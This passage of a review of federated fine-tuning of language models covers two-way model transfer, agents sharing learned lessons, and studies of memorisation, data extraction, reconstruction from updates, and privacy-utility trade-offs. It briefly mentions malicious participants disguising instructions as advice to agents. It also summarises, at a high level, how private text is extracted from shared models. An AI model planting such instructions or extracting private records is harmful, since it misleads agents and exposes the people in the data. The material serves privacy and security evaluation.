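The FedCoLLM paper followed in November 2024. Fan and colleagues tested four clients and three pairs of models on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests. The pairs were GPT-2 Large with GPT-2 Small, OPT-6.7B with OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA2-7B with LLaMA2-1.3B. Each upload contained 0.23% of LLaMA2-1.3B's parameters. The small models beat ordinary federated averaging in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 points on average. LLaMA2-1.3B scored 57.7% on CommonsenseQA, against 56.8% with federated averaging and 56.1% when each client trained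 alone. LLaMA2-7B rose from 39.5% to 67.1% on the same test, close to the 69.0% it reached with pooled data. But here too the server trained on its own labelled data, and the paper has no baseline for that data alone.

Both papers used public benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning, rather than the specialised records that motivate the framework. Neither used a server model larger than seven billion parameters, although the 2023 description of FedCoLLM paired LLaMA-7B with LLaMA-65B. The tests are decent evidence that a large model can help small private ones a little, but much weaker evidence that the small models help the large one.

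### Later work on two-way learning

In February 2025, *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* still treated two-way transfer as an unsolved problem, but the field was growing. That October, *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* listed several methods by which large and small models improve each other, including FedMKT and CrossLM. In CrossLM, the large model writes synthetic training examples and the clients' models judge their quality.

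*Federated Reasoning Distillation Framework with Model Learnability-Aware Data Allocation* (2026) criticises FedMKT, FedCoLLM and CrossLM for overlooking the limits of small models. A larger model is not always the best teacher, because a small model may lack the capacity to learn from it. FedMKT checks whether the teacher does better than the student on an example, but not whether the student can learn from that example. The paper's method, LaDa, adds a filter that chooses training examples to suit each pair of large and small models.

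### Sharing what agents learn

Yang's own work has moved on to agents. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, published in October, Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) supply the framework missing from PolyU's account of Yang's 2025 talk. They argue that exchanging model parameters is not enough, because an agent's ability also depends on its memory, its tools, how it judges success, and its store of rules and skills. Agents at different organisations could improve one another by sharing any of these.

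The paper's running example is a group of banks whose agents verify customers' identities. One agent might learn to standardise the spelling of foreign names before searching a company registry, or find that three wrong one-time codes lock an account for 30 minutes. Its bank could share such lessons without sending the records behind them. It would first check that enough separate cases support each lesson and remove anything that identifies a customer.

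Lessons of this kind are much smaller than adapters. The systems that Yang and colleagues reviewed sent about 76 megabytes per round for an adapter, but only 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes per run for updates to skills. But text is easier for an attacker to read. A carelessly written lesson may quote a record that the attacker would otherwise have to reconstruct from an adapter. Even a general rule with no customer data can be a trade secret. And because agents act on what they read, a malicious participant could send instructions disguised as advice. None of the reviewed methods that exchange text or rules has a formal privacy mechanism, and only two test their uploads for leaks.

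The new framework corrects a weakness of the 2023 one. In the version with fixed limits, each client has its own cap on leakage, so a low average can't hide one badly exposed bank. The framework also requires that no client end up worse off than it would have been alone. To ensure this, a client tests each incoming lesson on tasks it has set aside, and keeps the lesson only if the measured gain is at least 2e, where

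e = √(((m + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2n))

m is the number of lessons offered, n is the number of test tasks, and η is now the accepted chance of ending up worse off. With ten lessons, 1,000 tasks and a 5% chance, e is about 0.073. A lesson would have to raise the agent's success rate by almost 15 percentage points to be admitted, and even with 10,000 tasks it would have to raise it by 4.6. Most of the gains that clients made in the 2024 language-model tests were smaller than that. Yang and colleagues suggest filtering lessons or testing them in batches, which would reduce the required gain, but their paper proposes a framework and doesn't test a working system.

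## Do the worries hold, and does federated training answer them?

The tests of FATE-LLM's schemes measured accuracy and communication, so evidence on privacy has to come from other studies. Someone could extract private text either by prompting the finished model until it repeats its training data or by reconstructing the data from the updates that clients upload. Studies of these two methods have reached quite different results.

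### What models memorise

Ordinary language models do memorise some of their training text. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, tested several generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. They gave the models the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of about a million passages from the training data, and compared the next 50 tokens the models produced with the original text. Every version trained in the ordinary way reproduced some passages, though newer versions reproduced fewer.

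Counting only exact copies underestimates the risk that text can be extracted from a model. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports one passage for which the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy with at most five edits was 86%. In its tests of Llama 2 models on books, the risk generally grew with model size.

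However, memorised text is not always private. Google's researchers found no personal information in the passages that Gemma 3 had memorised (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). This is reassuring about models trained mostly on web pages, but a hospital's fine-tuning data is largely personal information.

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, studied a case closer to the hospital's. They fine-tuned models with three clients that held different sets of medical questions, and mixed in clinical records from a research collection. They included 30% of the records ten times each, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of records. Full fine-tuning produced memorisation rates they called "alarmingly high". LoRA reduced the rates by up to a factor of ten,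 with little loss of accuracy on medical tests. This is encouraging for FATE-LLM, which relies on LoRA, but some memorisation remained.

### An attack from inside the federation

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, studied whether a curious client could recover other clients' text from the shared model it receives each round. They fine-tuned Llama models of four sizes with four clients for 60 rounds, using each training example only once. Their main results come from the emails of Enron, a failed American energy company.

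In one test, researchers gave the model the first 80% of an email and compared its ending with the real one. The table shows the percentage of endings that were almost identical to the original (a Rouge-L score above 0.95).

| Rounds | 1B parameters | 3B | 8B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 31–40 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 51–60 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

These rates are low, and the attacker must already have most of the email. But a small percentage of a large archive can still affect many people. The researchers also looked for names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates and web links in the 30% of endings that the 8B model completed best. After 60 rounds, the model correctly reproduced 44 of 118 such details, compared with 14 of 84 after three rounds. These proportions are higher than they would be for all emails because only the best completions were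 checked, and some of the details may have been easy to guess from the text the model was given.

A client can also learn more by comparing the shared models from successive rounds, because the differences show what the model learned in the latest round. For the 8B model, comparing them increased leakage by 13.4%. Someone who sees only the finished model can't do this, so federated learning's repeated exchanges create a risk that ordinary training on pooled data does not. Secure aggregation can't prevent it, because every client is supposed to receive the shared model.

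Guo and colleagues tried several defences. Adding noise for differential privacy and penalising large changes to the model both reduced leakage, but they also made it harder for the model to learn. Starting from a model with safety training helped only partly. With LoRA, the 1B and 3B models leaked little but also learned little, while the 13B model still leaked.

The last result seems to conflict with Bossy and colleagues' finding that LoRA makes a model only slightly less useful, but the two teams measured different things. Guo's team judged learning by the error on the training data, which falls whether a model memorises the data or learns something useful. Bossy's team used separate medical tests, which are better evidence of whether LoRA makes a model less useful.

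### Reconstructing data from updates

Baochun Li, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has argued that federated learning protects data better than its critics think. In the abstract of an undated talk, *Does Federated Learning Preserve Data Privacy?*, Li reported that published claims about reconstructing data from updates did not hold up in experiments with images or language.

The main reason is that published attacks often assume unusually easy conditions. If a client takes one training step on one example, the change in its model reveals a lot about that example. In practice, a client takes many steps on many examples before uploading anything, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) had already concluded from tests on images that earlier work probably exaggerated the danger.

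A dishonest server could try to get round this by sending clients a model altered to make their updates reveal more. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, examined such attacks and found that the effective ones either leave signs that clients can detect or depend on conditions that are rare in practice. The attack they found hardest to detect works on image models with a component that many modern designs no longer use. Text is also harder for attackers to recover, because it consists of separate symbols and can't be adjusted gradually towards the right answer as an image can.

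Li's findings don't contradict those of Guo and colleagues, because the curious client in Guo's tests never sees another client's update. Together, the results suggest that a bank in a well-run federation should worry less about its uploads than about what the shared model has memorised.

European regulators have been similarly cautious. In a joint report, the data protection authorities for Spain and the EU's own institutions (AEPD and EDPS, 2025) welcomed federated learning's lack of a central store of records, which limits the damage from any single breach. They thought reconstructing data from updates would be difficult and would recover only a fraction of it. But they warned against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous, and asked for a legal and technical analysis of each system. The report is a factual account and does not set EDPS policy.

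### The price of protection

Yang has helped to show why no protection is likely to be perfect. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, a paper with Yang as its last author, proved that under certain assumptions

C₁ ≤ ε_p + C₂ × ε_u

Here ε_p is again the leakage, measured by the change in an attacker's beliefs. ε_u is the utility loss, or how much the protection worsens the model's performance. C₁ is how much the updates would leak without protection, and C₂ depends on the data, the attack and the type of protection.

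The proof treats the attacker's possible beliefs as points with distances between them. C₁ is the distance between the attacker's original beliefs and those formed from unprotected updates. If the attacker's beliefs stay close to the original ones after seeing protected updates, they must be far from the beliefs that unprotected updates would produce, so the protection must have changed the updates a lot. The paper assumes that only a limited share of the possible models perform almost as well as the best one, so large changes will tend to produce a worse model.

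Suppose C₁ is 0.3 and C₂ is 2. If the clients want to cut leakage to 0.1, the utility loss must be at least (0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, which is ten percentage points if utility means accuracy. But if C₂ is 2,000, the minimum loss is only 0.0001, or a hundredth of a point. C₂ can easily be large, because it contains the factor e^(2ξ) − 1, where ξ is the logarithm of the greatest change an update could make to the attacker's estimate of how likely any dataset is. If an update could make a dataset seem up to 100 times more likely, the factor is 9,999.

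So leakage and utility loss can't both be zero if unprotected updates leak anything, but the theorem doesn't show that good privacy requires a large loss of utility. Encryption can protect updates with little effect on accuracy, but it requires much more computing and communication, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to include efficiency.

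Sinha and colleagues measured how much performance a model loses when it is strongly protected against memorisation. They trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, entirely with differential privacy, and detected no memorisation in the test that had found it in every ordinary Gemma model. But VaultGemma scored 51.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 71.3% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2% against 39.8%. The researchers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

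Even this guarantee covers only single sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its ε is 2, so one sequence can make any result at most about 7.4 times more likely (ignoring the tiny δ). The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the standard bound multiplies ε by seven, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million. A hospital would face the same problem if it protected each document separately but one patient's details appeared in many documents.

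### Is public text running out?

Fan and colleagues cited a 2022 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that developers would exhaust high-quality public text before 2026. Villalobos's team revised the forecast in 2024, this time counting carefully filtered web pages as usable. They estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, although the true figure could be several times smaller or larger. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), Jiang, Luo and colleagues still gave the earlier date as a reason for federated training.

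VaultGemma's training set contained 13 trillion tokens, about 4% of the estimated stock. A set of that size would have to double between four and five times to match the stock, which is plausible within a decade but hardly an emergency. The original deadline has passed, and models have continued to improve rapidly.

One reason is that developers no longer depend only on human-written text. Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, was trained on a mixture that was about 40% synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, requires problems and a way to check the answers, but no human solutions. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised a model's score on an American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

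Neither method fully replaces private data. A program can check a calculation or a piece of code, but it can't easily check whether a doctor chose the right treatment for a patient. Synthetic patient records may reflect the information about a disease in a model's training data, but they can't show how an unusual group of patients in one hospital responded to a new drug. Specialised data can reasonably be called scarce even if text in general is not.

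This shortage differs from the one in the forecasts, which concern pre-training, when a model learns language and general knowledge from enormous amounts of text. Kang and colleagues' framework deals with fine-tuning, which needs far less text. A hospital with a million letters of 1,000 tokens each would have a billion tokens, so it would take 13,000 such hospitals to match VaultGemma's dataset. Their letters could be very useful for training a medical model, but they would do little to replace web text in pre-training.

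Private data can also be of poor quality, and federated learning makes this harder to detect. AEPD and EDPS point out that nobody can directly compare different clients' records or check the quality of the whole dataset. For example, two hospitals might use the same code for different conditions without either noticing.

### Federated pre-training

Private data can relieve a shortage of pre-training data only if institutions can pre-train models together. Pre-training takes a great deal of computing power. Wu and colleagues cite a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that took 21 days to train on 2,048 GPUs, or about a million GPU-hours. Jiang and colleagues call joint training from scratch impractical for most clients.

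Federated training has nevertheless worked at a moderate scale. In 2024, Lorenzo Sani and colleagues pre-trained models of up to seven billion parameters by federated averaging, using a system called Photon, and reported results at least as good as those of central training. That year, Prime Intellect also trained INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. Prime Intellect used a related method in which the computers exchange updates only occasionally.

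Both projects used public text. They show that participants can train a fairly large model together without the fast connections of a single data centre, but not that banks or hospitals would contribute their records or could afford the hardware. Federated pre-training would also put far more private text at risk of being memorised than fine-tuning does, and no one has shown that a large model can be pre-trained this way with strong differential privacy and remain competitive.

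### Who benefits from sharing the cost?

Federated fine-tuning can help a firm that has some computing power but too little data. Wu and colleagues cite results in which models fine-tuned by clients alone scored up to 7% lower than federated ones on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The arrangement is less attractive if the server belongs to a large AI company. In two of Kang and colleagues' three settings, training can improve the server's model, which the clients may have to pay to use.

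*Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* expresses the two-way setting as a sum of the clients' losses, weighted by α, and the server's losses, weighted by 1 − α. At an α of 0.9, training would mainly serve the clients. The formula doesn't specify who chooses α. A company that owns the only suitable large model would have a strong bargaining position and could sell the improved version to the clients' competitors.

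The technical design also protects the model's owner. Offsite tuning withholds the model's middle layers, and FedMKT and FedCoLLM never send clients the large model at all. The paper on the ten problems describes watermarks partly as a defence against "unauthorized use by individual clients". Owners might refuse to take part without such protections, but with them the owner keeps the most capable model while clients keep their data. Federated learning can therefore prevent data from becoming concentrated and still make AI capabilities more concentrated.

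Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, offer the best reply to the worry about domination. A group of hospitals can download one, fine-tune it with FedHomoLLM and keep the result, using a server only to add up their updates. This depends more on the release of the models than on federated learning. The hospitals still need the expertise and hardware to run the model, and they rely on a few developers to keep publishing good ones.

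In September 2026, Hongxia Yang warned about the concentration of data, which federated learning does address. Her own remedy is model fusion. Each organisation trains a model on its own data, and a developer then combines the finished models, either by merging their parameters or by training a new model to imitate them. The organisations can work independently, without repeatedly exchanging updates.

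Because the organisations share finished models only once, fusion prevents a curious participant from comparing successive versions. But it has weaknesses of its own. Whoever combines the models may see each one separately, including anything it has memorised, whereas secure aggregation would have hidden each model among the others. Each organisation must also be able to train a useful model alone, which is hard for those with the least data. Someone still has to decide who owns the combined model.

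### Obstacles that Yang and co-authors acknowledge

*Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* covers many of these difficulties. Yang and his co-authors write that the field lacks a solid theoretical foundation. They extend the no-free-lunch result to prompts, saying that a user who disguises a prompt to protect its contents must accept some leakage or a less useful answer. They also say that existing ways of discouraging attacks are inadequate because foundation models can memorise and repeat training data.

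Paying participants fairly is another problem. A simple method is to pay each client according to how much worse the model becomes without it. But if two banks hold much the same data, the model loses almost nothing when either leaves, so both would earn almost nothing even if their data is essential. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a client adds to every possible group of the others. The number of groups to evaluate grows from 1,024 with ten clients to more than a billion with 30. Researchers use approximations, but the paper still lists the computation required as an unsolved problem for models with billions of parameters.

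Federated training must also handle client data that shifts over time. A model that learns new tasks may forget old ones, and some of what it learns from one client may contradict what it has learned from another.

Removing data is harder still. European law can give people a right to have their data erased, and a client may want to withdraw. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, which takes a great deal of computation. Methods that need less computation try to adjust the existing model to resemble the one that retraining would have produced. But the withdrawn data has influenced the updates that other clients made in later rounds, and those clients may have kept copies of the earlier model.
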